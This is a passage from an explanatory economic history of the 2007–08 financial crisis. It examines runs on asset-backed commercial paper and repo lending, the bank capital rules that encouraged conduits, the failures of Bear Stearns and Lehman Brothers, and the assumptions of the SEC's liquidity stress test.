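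Confidence in markets probably explains more. Kohn's reply shows that it was strong at the top of the Fed, and a 2017 article offers some evidence of how it worked in practice. *Seeing Like the Fed*, by Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz, analyzed transcripts of the meetings at which Fed officials set interest rates. It found that the officials tended to interpret bad news favorably and relied mainly on macroeconomic theory, which gave them little help in connecting foreclosures with the securities built on mortgages and the danger to the wider economy. Most of the Fed's thinking on supervision would be expected to appear elsewhere, but the transcripts show what its most senior officials had in mind.

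Others shared the officials' confidence. Pozsar and colleagues conclude that credit rating agencies, risk managers, investors and regulators all underestimated how far the prices of highly rated securities would fall together in a crisis. Many of these people had their own money at stake, which makes it hard to blame the failure mainly on industry pressure. A firm that expected a run would have wanted to protect itself even while it lobbied against regulation.

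Industry pressure may also have played a part, more slowly. Money funds, investment banks and the banks that sold them credit lines all earned money from the existing boundary, and moving it would have imposed an immediate cost to prevent a loss that might never happen. Corrigan recalled that by the mid to late 1980s, competition and technology had made it impractical to keep defending the old separation of banking from securities. With the 1999 law, Congress largely ratified what markets and regulators had already done. It changed the rules for banks to fit the new market but did little to extend the safeguards to that market.

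The economist Jon Danielsson has pointed out that officials usually prevent the crises they see coming, so the crises that do happen are mostly ones they missed. The 2007 crisis alone therefore doesn't show that regulators generally fail to see crises coming, since nobody can count the ones their foresight prevented. Similarly, people remember Rajan's speech because a crisis followed, and have forgotten most of the gloomy speeches that weren't followed by one.

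That argument is only a partial excuse. It applies best to what was hard to foresee in 2006, such as which market would suffer a run first and how far losses on American mortgages would spread. It was public knowledge that commercial paper, repos and money fund shares had no federal insurance and that their holders could pull out quickly. Some lenders had already done so in 1970 and 1998.

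## Asset-backed commercial paper: the first run, August 2007

The run of 2007 began in asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), a market that ordinary banks had largely built. ABCP is short-term debt that a special company issues to fund a pool of loans or securities. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that the amount outstanding in the United States doubled between January 2004 and July 2007, to $1.3 trillion. That made ABCP the country's largest money market instrument, ahead of Treasury bills. Over the next five months, the market shrank by about 30 percent.

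### How a conduit worked

A bank could fund mortgages without keeping them on its balance sheet by setting up a separate company, called a conduit. The conduit bought the mortgages, or other loans and securities, with money it raised by selling commercial paper, mainly to money market funds. The assets typically matured in three to five years and the paper in 30 days or less, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

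Investors had no deposit insurance and often knew little about what a conduit owned. They relied on its sponsor, the bank behind it, which usually promised to pay if the conduit could not sell new paper. The strongest promise, a credit guarantee, required the sponsor to pay regardless of what happened to the assets. The far more common liquidity guarantee required it to pay unless the assets were in default. The contracts defined default by a measure that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on payments, so the paper nearly always matured before the assets counted as in default. Investors who heard bad news could decline to renew and collect from the bank, which left them with little of the risk of bad loans.

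Other conduits offered investors less protection. Some sold extendible notes, which let the conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, leaving more time for the assets to default. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) bought highly rated securities and funded them partly with longer-term notes that had no guarantee. Their sponsors did not promise to cover all their commercial paper. SIVs planned to raise cash by selling assets if investors left, which would be much harder if other SIVs were selling similar bonds at once. In July 2007 the rating agency Moody's titled a report on SIVs "An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom." Subprime mortgages are loans to home buyers with weak credit records.

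Commercial banks sponsored about 74 percent of the paper at the start of 2007. Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $91 billion. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public bank, had $12.5 billion outstanding against capital of $1.3 billion.

### What the bank saved

Banks had to fund roughly 8 percent of an ordinary loan with capital, but a smaller share of a promise to lend later. Under the American rule in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a bank multiplied the size of its promise by a "conversion factor" and treated the result like a loan. For a qualifying promise of one year or less, the factor was 10 percent. A $1 billion promise therefore counted as $100 million of loans and required roughly $8 million of capital.

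The table shows this calculation for $1 billion of assets. Securities rated AAA required only a fifth as much capital as ordinary loans, so the dollar amounts are smaller, but the proportional saving is the same.

| How the bank was exposed | Capital for ordinary loans | Capital for AAA securities |
|---|---|---|
| Assets on its own balance sheet | $80 million | $16 million |
| Promise of more than one year (50 percent factor) | $40 million | $8 million |
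| Promise of one year or less, as regulators first proposed (20 percent) | $16 million | $3.2 million |
| Promise of one year or less, final rule (10 percent) | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Promise of one year or less, before the rule (0 percent) | none | none |

The $8 million figure is a little too low for many conduits. Their sponsors typically also guaranteed 5 to 10 percent of the assets against credit losses, and the full capital requirement applied to that portion. Including the guarantee raises the total for ordinary loans to between $12 million and $15 million, still less than a fifth of the $80 million.

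As the last row shows, the 2004 rule raised the charge on short-term promises. It still helped banks, mainly by letting them leave conduit assets out of the calculation permanently. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar companies, and after it collapsed in 2001, the body that sets American accounting standards began requiring banks to put many conduits back on their balance sheets. Without an exemption, the banks would have had to hold the full 8 percent in capital against those conduits' assets.

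A second test, the leverage ratio, compared capital with total assets and had no such exemption. According to Acharya and colleagues, banks got around that too by selling outsiders a thin slice of a conduit's expected losses, worth perhaps 0.1 percent of its assets. That was enough for accountants to treat the conduit as someone else's, although the bank would still bear nearly all of any serious loss. Citigroup restructured $93 billion of conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

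Conduits probably made sense for banks only because they saved capital. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding full capital would have cost a bank about $4 million a year for each $1 billion of assets, while the conduit brought in about $1 million in fees. The fee figure comes from only two banks, but other evidence supports the conclusion. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. They did not sponsor more paper with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved no capital.

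The timing is weaker evidence. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004, after the exemption. But by then a housing boom was also giving conduits plenty of mortgages to buy.

### August 9, 2007

Subprime defaults rose through the first half of 2007. On August 6 American Home Mortgage, a lender without a bank charter, declared bankruptcy, and its conduit used its right to delay repaying investors. Those investors had bought the paper as a near-substitute for cash and had to wait for their money while earning interest well below the market rate.

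The event that most accounts treat as the start of the crisis came three days later and involved investment funds rather than a conduit. BNP Paribas, a large French bank, said that three funds it managed had about 35 percent of their assets in American subprime securities, all rated AAA or AA. The funds shrank from €2.075 billion on July 27 to €1.593 billion on August 7, and Domain-b (2007) reported that most of the decline came from investors pulling out. On August 9 the bank announced that it had suspended withdrawals. BNP Paribas (2007) blamed a "complete evaporation of liquidity" in parts of the American market, which it said made some assets impossible to value "regardless of their quality or credit rating."

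The funds were tiny compared with the ABCP market, but investors everywhere saw the announcement and knew that others had seen it, which made it the kind of signal Diamond thought a run needed. The announcement suggested that a AAA rating no longer guaranteed a buyer. Within a day, the rate conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate banks paid each other.

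Two of the three funds reopened on August 28. BNP Paribas reported that their value had fallen by only 0.97 and 1.78 percent since August 7. The bank had devised a new method to value them, so these figures did not reflect pure market prices, but they suggest that the immediate problem was a lack of buyers. Still, the investors' fears had some basis. An index of AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages later fell by as much as 60 percent.

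### Which programs had runs

The most detailed study of the run is *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* by Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), three economists at the Federal Reserve. It uses records of nearly 700,000 sales of new paper in 2007, covering all 349 ABCP programs in the American market. The economists matched 303 of the programs to rating agency reports, which gave the type of assets, the sponsor and the form of support.

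They counted a program as entering a run in any week when more than 10 percent of its paper came due and it sold no new paper. The run lasted until the program sold paper again. This definition misses programs that sold only a little. It also doesn't distinguish programs that found no buyers from those that thought borrowing was too expensive, although both had to find the cash elsewhere. Interest rates suggest that lenders were pulling back, since the kinds of program that had the most runs also paid the highest rates when they could sell.

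Before August, fewer than 5 percent of programs were in a run in any week. Within weeks of the BNP Paribas announcement, the share passed 30 percent, and by the end of the year it was about 40 percent, or more than 120 programs. Earlier in 2007, a program in a run typically had a 20 to 50 percent chance of selling paper again the following week, but by December the chance was close to zero.

The amount outstanding fell from $1,163 billion at the end of July to $976 billion a month later and $816 billion at the end of December. These totals are lower than those of Acharya and colleagues, but both studies show a steep fall. It differed greatly by type of program:

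| Type of program | Assets | Bank support | July 2007 | December 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-seller | Loans and unpaid bills bought from many firms | Full | $525 billion | $469 billion | −11% |
| Securities arbitrage | Highly rated securities | Full | $148 billion | $102 billion | −31% |
| SIV | Highly rated securities | Not full | $84 billion | $15 billion | −82% |
| Single-seller mortgage | One lender's mortgages | Implied only | $23 billion | $2 billion | −91% |

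SIVs and securities arbitrage programs both had about a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage securities without government backing, but only the arbitrage programs had full bank support. The arbitrage programs lost less than a third of their funding, while the SIVs lost most of theirs. Investors apparently cared at least as much about who would repay them as about what the programs owned.

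Covitz and colleagues then estimated how much each feature raised the chance of a run. In August, being an SIV added about 27 percentage points, the right to delay repayment added 35, and a lower credit rating added 46. But even after allowing for these features, programs of every kind were 11 to 25 points more likely to have a run from mid-August through September than in the first week of August. From October on, most of this general effect was no longer statistically significant.

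Covitz and colleagues took the general effect as a sign that the early runs were partly indiscriminate. It moved with the interest rates banks charged each other, but they found no consistent link with the price of subprime securities. Investors may have doubted whether the banks could honor all their promises at once. The effect doesn't prove panic, because it picks up anything that changed for all programs in the same week, including real bad news about the banks. The model also fitted the data only moderately well, so much of what determined which programs had runs remains unexplained.

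The 2009 version had "panic" in its subtitle, but the published article, *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2013), stresses that runs were related to the risks of each program and of the wider financial system. Michel (2022), in *The Contagion Concoction*, cites the published article as evidence against the usual story of contagion, in which frightened investors flee good and bad borrowers alike. Michel also points out that the market never froze, since many programs kept selling paper at shorter maturities.

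Michel is right that investors increasingly discriminated among programs. But a selective run can still do damage, and shorter maturities made the remaining programs more fragile because more of their paper came up for renewal each week.

### Who paid

Very few investors lost money. Acharya and colleagues tracked the conduits through rating agency announcements and found that 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. None of the defaulted paper had a credit or liquidity guarantee. The default rate was 7.4 percent for extendible notes and 16.6 percent for paper from SIVs. These rates may be a little high, because the researchers assumed a default whenever they found no statement that investors had been repaid.

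The sponsors therefore bore most of the losses on the assets. Acharya and colleagues estimated that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while investors lost $2 billion to $5 billion. The totals are rough because, without public data on what conduit assets lost, the researchers assumed a loss of 5 percent for the low estimate and 15 percent for the high one. The conclusion that banks bore nearly all of the loss is much firmer, since it follows from who got repaid.

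Share prices give some independent support. In the three days around August 9, shares of a bank with conduits as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares of a bank with none. The gap is small, perhaps because shareholders had not yet understood the promises, but there was no such gap in the previous seven months.

The promises ruined a few sponsors. Sachsen Landesbank could not honor its own and needed a bailout on August 17. Citigroup was able to honor its promises, and on December 13 it also agreed to support its SIVs. Eight days later, it and two other large banks abandoned their plan for a joint fund to back paper from SIVs. Banks that expected to have to honor more of their promises held on to their cash and became reluctant to lend to each other. Banks also lost conduits as major buyers of the AAA securities they made out of new mortgages.

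### How far outside the perimeter?

The separation between a bank and the conduit it sponsored was partly a legal fiction. The conduit was outside the regulatory perimeter, but the bank had promised it a credit line. When investors left, the assets or their losses came back to the bank, which had insured deposits and could borrow from the Fed. Luttrell and colleagues note that such credit lines gave conduits indirect support from the public safety net.

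Investors in asset-backed commercial paper had no deposit insurance. In bank-sponsored programs, they could run as if no bank stood behind the paper, yet the losses still fell on banks. Lenders and asset managers without bank charters had also set up many programs, often with weaker support.

Michel argues that this activity had the regulators' "explicit blessing," and the text of the 2004 rule largely supports that claim. In it, the four federal bank regulators wrote that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure" to their conduits. They had noticed the main weakness, that a conduit might call on the bank at the first sign of trouble with its assets, so they ended the zero charge. They proposed a factor of 20 percent. Seven of the commenters called it too high, mostly because past losses had been low, and the regulators settled on 10 percent.

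Losses had been low, and no ABCP program had defaulted for years, but investors had kept renewing the paper during that period. The record was therefore little guide to what would happen if many conduits needed their banks' support at once. Covitz and colleagues think it implausible that private banks could have supported the whole $1.2 trillion market in that case.

Michel uses the regulators' approval to argue against extending bank-like rules to other firms. For this market, the evidence points to a simpler remedy, which was to make already regulated sponsors hold as much capital against their promises to support conduits as against loans. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the 30 largest sponsors would have needed another $69 billion, about 6 percent of their core capital. The extra capital would not have covered every possible loss, but most of these conduits would probably never have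 been set up, because they would have lost money from the start.

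## Repo lending and the fall of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

When investors stopped buying asset-backed commercial paper in August 2007, most of them could collect from a sponsoring bank. The large investment banks had no sponsor. They financed about half of their assets with repo loans, many of which came due every morning, and had to find the cash themselves if lenders didn't renew. Bear Stearns lost its lenders in one week in March 2008 and agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15 of that year.

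There is good evidence that lenders ran from these two firms. Economists still disagree about whether they ran from the repo market as a whole, largely because nobody collected full data on it at the time.

### One overnight repo

Suppose a money market fund has $95 million that it may need back tomorrow, and an investment bank holds bonds worth $100 million that it needs to pay for. The bank sells the fund the bonds for $95 million and promises to buy them back the next day for about $13,000 more, which is one night's interest at 5 percent a year. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) defines the haircut as *h* = 1 − *F*/*C*, where *F* is the loan amount and *C* is the market value of the collateral. The haircut in this example is 5 percent.

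The next day, the bank can repay the fund and take back its bonds, or the two can renew the loan for another night. By renewing, an investment bank could hold the same bonds for months with money borrowed one day at a time. If the fund declined to renew, the bank had to find another lender that day or raise the cash by selling assets.

If the bank goes bankrupt overnight, the repo exemption in bankruptcy law lets the fund sell the bonds at once, so the fund loses nothing as long as the sale covers what it is owed. A court upheld this exemption after American Home Mortgage, the lender that failed just before the run of August 2007, sued Lehman Brothers.

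For anyone with more cash than deposit insurance would cover, a repo worked much like a bank deposit. In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick (2010) call the repo lenders "depositors." These lenders earned interest, could withdraw their cash by not renewing the loan, and held collateral in place of insurance. They could also pledge the bonds they had received to borrow from someone else, so a single bond could back a chain of loans. The Fed counted some repos in M3, a broad measure of the money supply, until it stopped publishing M3 in March 2006.

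But collateral was a weaker protection than deposit insurance, because a repo lender whose borrower defaulted got bonds instead of cash and had to sell them, perhaps just when other lenders were selling the same kind. Money market funds had a particular reason to avoid being left with the bonds, since SEC rules limited how many long-term or hard-to-sell securities they could own. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011) point out in *Repo Runs* that a fund might not be allowed to keep even a 30-year Treasury bond. A fund's shareholders might also leave if they read that it had lent to a troubled firm, however good the collateral. So funds had reason to pull out early even if they expected to get all their money back.

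### Tri-party and bilateral repo

The borrowers in this market were mainly dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for themselves and their clients. The investment banks were among the largest. Money market funds usually lent to them through tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. In the United States, the clearing banks were JPMorgan Chase and the Bank of New York Mellon. They held the securities, valued them and checked that the dealer had delivered enough. The lender agreed to accept any security of a certain type, such as Treasury bonds.

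In bilateral repo, the two sides settle the trade themselves. Dealers used it to lend to each other and to hedge funds, and to obtain particular bonds. The bilateral and tri-party markets were connected because a dealer could lend to a hedge fund in bilateral repo, take the fund's bonds as collateral, and then pledge the same bonds to borrow from a money market fund in tri-party repo.

Under tri-party repo's daily unwind, the clearing bank returned the lenders' cash and the dealers' securities every morning, even if a loan had several days left to run, and then lent to the dealers itself until the evening. Lenders were therefore exposed to a dealer only from about 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. Copeland and colleagues suggest that lenders may have felt they could always get out before a dealer failed, and so paid less attention to haircuts. Changing a haircut also meant amending a legal agreement, which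 could take a day or two. Dealers lending in the bilateral market, by contrast, were used to selling collateral and could protect themselves by asking for more of it.

### What a higher haircut does

The haircut *h* limits how much a firm can own. To hold assets worth *A*, a firm can borrow (1 − *h*)*A* and has to pay for the remaining *hA* itself. If its own funds are *E*, then *hA* cannot exceed *E*, so it can hold at most *E*/*h* in assets.

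With a haircut of 2 percent, a firm can hold $100 million of bonds using $2 million of its own money and $98 million from lenders. If the haircut rises to 10 percent, the same $2 million supports only $20 million of bonds. The firm then has to sell $80 million of bonds to repay its loans, even though nobody has defaulted and the bonds have kept their value. These figures are the most a firm could hold at each haircut. Most firms held less, and they might also have had other ways to raise cash.

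If the sales push prices down, the firm has to sell even more. A 1 percent fall in the price of these bonds costs the firm $1 million, half of its own funds. The remaining $1 million supports only $10 million of bonds at a 10 percent haircut, so the firm has to sell about $10 million more than it first expected. A 2 percent fall would leave it with nothing. Lenders who see the price dropping also have reason to worry about what they could get for the collateral. If they raise the haircut to 20 percent, the firm can hold only $5 million of bonds. Every other firm that owns the same bonds has lost money too, and may have to start selling. Geithner had described much the same loop in February 2007, but with hedge funds as the borrowers.

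A higher haircut therefore takes cash from a borrower much as a withdrawal takes cash from a bank. If a lender that lent $100 against a $100 bond will now lend only $90, the borrower has to come up with the other $10 by the next renewal.

### Was there a run on the whole market?

Gorton and Metrick (2009), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, argued that this process explained the crisis, which they called "a system-wide bank run." Their data covered the haircuts that one high-quality dealer faced in repo trades with other high-quality dealers, for nine types of collateral. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008. To illustrate the possible effect, they supposed a $10 trillion market, in which an average haircut of 20 percent would leave borrowers $2 trillion short.

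They also used prices for 392 securities and related contracts to study how trouble with subprime mortgages had spread to bonds unrelated to housing, such as those backed by car loans, credit card debt and student loans. The extra interest that investors demanded on many non-housing bonds rose and fell with a measure of how much banks distrusted each other, but showed no clear link to an index of subprime securities. The measure was the gap between the rate banks charged each other for three-month loans and a nearly riskless rate. It was about 0.08 percentage points in early 2007, jumped to 0.40 on August 9 and reached 3.64 in October 2008.

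Haircuts followed a different pattern, rising when collateral prices were about to become more volatile. This held for three of the five types of collateral that Gorton and Metrick could test, and it fits the idea that lenders worried about what they could sell the bonds for. Gorton and Metrick described these results only as correlations, because distrust of banks and doubts about collateral grew at the same time and they could not separate the causes.

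The haircut average gives each type of collateral equal weight, regardless of how much of it dealers used, and leaves out Treasury bonds. It also counts a type that nobody would lend against as a 100 percent haircut. Lenders stopped accepting three of the nine types, all securitized debt, in 2008. If all three were excluded by the peak, they would account for about 33 points of the average, and the other six would have had haircuts of around 25 percent. That is still a severe tightening, but the average does not mean that a typical repo borrower lost half of its funding.

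Krishnamurthy and colleagues collected data on repo lending by money market funds and by securities lenders, which lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive as collateral. Together they provided more than half of the cash in tri-party repo. Before the crisis, they had lent $196 billion against asset-backed securities that had no government support, enough to finance only about 4 percent of the amount outstanding. Asset-backed commercial paper financed 23 percent. By early 2009 the repo lending had fallen to about $14 billion. This drop of $182 billion looks like a run, but it was much smaller than the $662 billion drop in asset-backed commercial paper. It also came later, because this kind of repo lending kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed.

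The damage could still have been serious for particular firms. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were the dealers that depended most on this risky collateral, and they lost the most funding. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that heavy reliance on such collateral may have been partly a symptom of other weaknesses.

Copeland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from daily records of the main tri-party dealers between July 2008 and January 2010. Haircuts on Treasury and other government-backed securities, which made up 82 percent of the collateral, barely changed. On riskier securities they rose only from about 5 to 7 percent. Most dealers borrowed nearly the same amount from one day to the next. Total tri-party collateral fell gradually, from almost $2.5 trillion to a little over $1.5 trillion by mid-2009. Copeland and colleagues attribute this decline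 mostly to dealers shrinking, falling asset prices and the Fed's purchases of mortgage bonds.

Tri-party lenders may have kept lending partly because they expected the Fed to step in. It had been offering emergency loans to dealers since March 2008, before these records begin, so the records can't show how the market would have behaved without that support.

Copeland and colleagues' data also show that haircuts on risky collateral rose steeply in dealers' bilateral lending to hedge funds and other clients. For subprime securities, the gap between bilateral and tri-party haircuts reached more than 40 percentage points. This supports Gorton and Metrick's finding for the bilateral market but makes it hard to extend to tri-party repo.

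The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the repo industry, is harsher. It objects that Gorton and Metrick used only complicated securitized bonds and ignored Treasuries, tri-party repo, and lenders who cut off credit or shortened their loans. In Europe, where government bonds made up about 80 percent of repo collateral, ICMA estimates that higher haircuts reduced the value of collateral by less than 3 percent between June 2007 and June 2009, a period in which the repo market shrank by 28 percent.

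ICMA has a stake in this debate because Gorton and Metrick's work encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts. It is also wrong on one detail, since their haircut data included corporate bonds. But its main point about Treasuries is sound, and the European figures are good evidence that haircuts did not drive the decline there. The figures are weaker evidence that no run took place, because lenders can also run by refusing to renew loans, which withdraws more funding than raising haircuts does.

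Much of the disagreement depends on tri-party's share of the repo market. Tri-party repo peaked at $2.8 trillion in 2008. Gorton and Metrick took this to be 10 to 15 percent of American repo, which would make the total between $19 trillion and $28 trillion. Copeland and colleagues estimate that tri-party repo was about 40 percent of the $6.1 trillion that dealers were borrowing in July and August 2008, while ICMA suggests that it may have been almost two-thirds of the market. Tri-party's stability is stronger evidence against a general run if its share was larger.

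Adding up bilateral loans also counts some money more than once, as the gross estimate of shadow banking did. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that most cash entered the system through tri-party repo and that bilateral repo largely moved it around. But if large amounts came directly from foreign institutions or hedge funds, data on money market funds and securities lenders would not include them.

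*The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018) addressed the lack of evidence on lending amounts by matching private haircuts with the types of collateral that banks and dealers took to three of the Fed's emergency lending programs. If haircuts were cutting off private loans, firms should have taken more of the affected securities to the Fed, whose own haircuts hardly changed. The paper found that they did so after Lehman failed. In one program, a 10-percentage-point rise in the haircut on a type of collateral was associated with extra borrowing of about 0.23 percent of a firm's total assets in a week, or about $2.5 billion for a firm the size of Goldman Sachs.

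This suggests that market participants acted on the quoted haircuts. But it measures what firms took to the Fed, which may differ from what private lenders withdrew. The relationship was not statistically significant before Lehman's failure, and for the overnight program open to dealers it was not significant afterward either. The match was also incomplete, since the researchers could find private haircuts by type for only 39 percent of the collateral in one of the programs.

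Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) estimated in *Who Ran on Repo?* that net repo funding for American banks and dealers fell by about $900 billion, more than half of the total, between the second quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. In an earlier text, Gorton and Metrick pointed to foreign financial institutions, hedge funds and other lightly monitored pools of cash as the lenders who withdrew. These are the lenders the tri-party studies were most likely to miss.

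The most complete data so far support parts of both accounts. *Repo over the Financial Crisis* (Copeland and Martin, 2025) covers both tri-party and bilateral repo and finds that bilateral activity fell much more. But more than half of the overall decline was in loans backed by Treasury securities, the collateral lenders should have been most willing to accept. An earlier draft (Copeland and Martin, 2021) puts the fall in the second half of 2008 at $472 billion for repo backed by Treasuries and $328 billion for repo backed by other collateral.

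Copeland and Martin attribute much of the decline in Treasury repo to dealers trading less with their clients. Dealers use repo to borrow cash and also to obtain particular bonds for clients, and they did less of the latter after Lehman failed. Copeland and Martin found no significant link between how risky a dealer looked and how much repo business it lost with clients. Funding for lower-quality securities did suffer in both markets.

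| Study | What the data cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Metrick | One dealer's haircuts with other dealers, 2007 to early 2009 | Amounts lent, Treasuries and tri-party repo |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Amounts, terms and collateral for loans by money market funds and securities lenders | Bilateral repo and changes from day to day |
| Copeland and colleagues | Daily tri-party borrowing from July 2008, and haircuts on dealers' loans to clients | Bear Stearns's collapse and bilateral amounts |
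| Gorton and colleagues (2018) | Collateral that firms took to the Fed, matched with private haircuts | How much private lenders withdrew |
| Copeland and Martin | Amounts in every part of the market, by dealer and collateral | Who the dealers' clients were |

This evidence does not support calling the contraction in repo a system-wide run. Lenders pulled back sharply from risky securitized debt, and the bilateral market tightened much more than the tri-party market. But much of the total fall in repo reflected a drop in trading, so the total overstates how much funding dealers lost to frightened lenders. The evidence for a run is strongest for individual firms, beginning with Bear Stearns.

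### Bear Stearns, March 10–13, 2008

Bear Stearns was the first of the large investment banks to lose its funding. It had built up its emergency reserve of cash and easy-to-sell securities from $8.4 billion at the end of January to $21 billion in early March, and the SEC was checking the figure every day. On March 11, according to the Washington Examiner, SEC chairman Christopher Cox said he was comfortable with the amount of capital at Bear Stearns and the other investment banks.

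Two days later, most of the pool was gone. Cox published the daily figures in a letter to the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors:

| Date | Liquidity pool |
|---|---|
| Thursday, March 6 | $21.0 billion |
| Friday, March 7 | $18.0 billion |
| Monday, March 10 | $18.1 billion |
| Tuesday, March 11 | $11.5 billion |
| Wednesday, March 12 | $12.4 billion |
| Thursday, March 13 | $2.0 billion |

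According to *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008), rumors that Bear Stearns was short of cash began late on Monday and grew through the week. Tuesday's drop in Bear's liquidity pool may look worse than it was, because the letter's figures adjusted for a rule that protects customers' money show a slight rise, from $15.1 billion on Monday to $15.8 billion on Tuesday. The clearest sign of a run is the loss of more than $10 billion on Thursday.

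The rumors that Bear Stearns was short of cash caused a real shortage, because several groups withdrew at once. Repo lenders refused to renew their loans, even when Bear Stearns offered collateral worth more than the loan in agency securities, the debt of government-backed bodies such as Fannie Mae. Other firms would no longer lend it securities or clear its trades, and hedge funds that kept cash there moved it elsewhere. Cox (2008), in *Testimony Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets*, told the Senate that each departure encouraged others to leave.

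On Friday, March 14, the New York Fed provided Bear Stearns with temporary funding through JPMorgan Chase. The SEC (2008) said that day that the firm's liquidity had deteriorated significantly the day before. Over the weekend, Bear Stearns had to choose between filing for bankruptcy on Monday and selling itself to a larger partner, and on Sunday it agreed to sell.

Cox blamed Bear Stearns's collapse on a lack of confidence rather than a lack of capital. The firm had reported a capital ratio of 13.7 percent at the end of December and an estimated 13.5 percent at the end of February, well above the 10 percent that the Fed used to define a well-capitalized bank holding company. If the firm was sound, its collapse was close to the Diamond–Dybvig case, in which a run destroys a healthy bank.

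There is reason to be cautious about Cox's figures, because they came from Bear Stearns and he cited them while defending his agency's supervision. The ratio also compared capital with assets weighted by their official riskiness, and those weights treated highly rated mortgage securities as fairly safe. Lenders may have suspected losses that the ratio didn't yet show. In their historical research, Correia, Luck and Verner found that runs on American banks usually led to failure only when a bank was already weak. The daily figures show that Bear Stearns ran out of cash, but not whether it was solvent.

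### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

Lehman's tri-party lenders stayed until its final week. Copeland and colleagues counted about 70 lenders on an average day in July and 69 on Monday, September 8. The table shows how quickly this changed. In the table, riskier collateral means securities without federal backing, such as shares and corporate bonds.

| Date | Lenders | Lehman's average haircut compared with other large dealers | Share of riskier collateral |
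|---|---|---|---|
| September 8 | 69 | About the same | 31 percent |
| September 9 | 63 | About the same | 32 percent |
| September 10 | 50 | 0.5 points higher | 31 percent |
| September 11 | 48 | 0.7 points higher | 32 percent |
| September 12 | 41 | 1.1 points higher | 39 percent |
| September 15 | 16 | 4.1 points higher | 70 percent |

The value of the collateral Lehman pledged fell 12 percent between September 9 and 10, and another 26 percent between September 11 and 12. Its haircuts rose only a little before the bankruptcy, and most of the increase came from a shift toward riskier collateral. Lehman may have been selling its government bonds first because they were the easiest to turn into cash.

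Lenders caused only part of the decline. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner heard that Lehman had planned much of the reduction. Its hedge fund clients were also leaving and taking their securities with them, so it had less to pledge. Other trading partners were demanding collateral that it might otherwise have borrowed against. But the examiner reported that Fidelity, one of the largest tri-party lenders, had asked for its overnight money back on September 12.

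If lenders had raised their haircuts, Lehman would have had some warning and kept part of each loan. When a lender withdrew, Lehman had to repay the whole amount, often the next morning. Copeland and colleagues found that, for most dealers, changes in the cost of insuring against a dealer's default had almost no effect on its tri-party haircuts or borrowing. Lehman's experience suggests that this stability could end abruptly once lenders began to think a firm might fail.

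### What the SEC's stress test assumed

In 2004 the SEC set up the Consolidated Supervised Entities program to supervise investment banks as whole groups of companies. Its older rules had mainly covered their securities-trading subsidiaries. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all took part in the program.

The firms joined the program voluntarily. Compliance Week traces this to a gap in the supervision of investment bank groups, left by the 1999 law that removed most of the remaining barriers between commercial and investment banking. The firms had a reason to join because the program let their European operations avoid oversight by the European Union, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

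Each firm had to calculate its capital every month under the international standards for banks and warn the SEC if its capital ratio fell, or seemed likely to fall, below 10 percent. Because a firm with plenty of capital could still run out of cash, the SEC also required a liquidity test. The parent company had to be able to meet its expected payments for at least a year without new unsecured borrowing (loans without collateral).

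In some ways this was a demanding test, because a firm that passed could survive a year without any unsecured lenders. The test assumed that the firm would have to repay its unsecured debts as they came due, and firms generally also assumed that they couldn't raise cash by selling assets. The parent couldn't count on money held in its regulated subsidiaries either, because regulators in the United States or abroad might refuse to release it.

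But the test assumed that lenders holding good collateral would keep lending. Cox's letter of March 20 describes how the scenarios dealt with unsecured funding, and then how Bear Stearns lost its secured funding. Two weeks later, he told the Senate that neither the SEC's program nor any other existing regulatory model had considered that firms might be unable to borrow even against Treasury and agency securities. Supervisors of commercial banks had also assumed that secured loans might become more expensive in a crisis but would always be available.

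The assumption was reasonable for a lender concerned only with getting its money back, because a lender holding a Treasury bond it could sell immediately had little to lose if the borrower failed. It was less reasonable for a money market fund that could not keep the bond, or that feared its own shareholders would leave. Supervisors had tested whether the collateral was good enough, but had not allowed for lenders who didn't want to end up owning it.

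This mattered especially for investment banks because so much of their funding came from repo. On March 10, Bear Stearns had a pool of $18 billion meant to cover a year without unsecured loans, but it lasted only a few days when secured lenders left too. The test did not require the pool to grow with the amount of repo that came due each morning.

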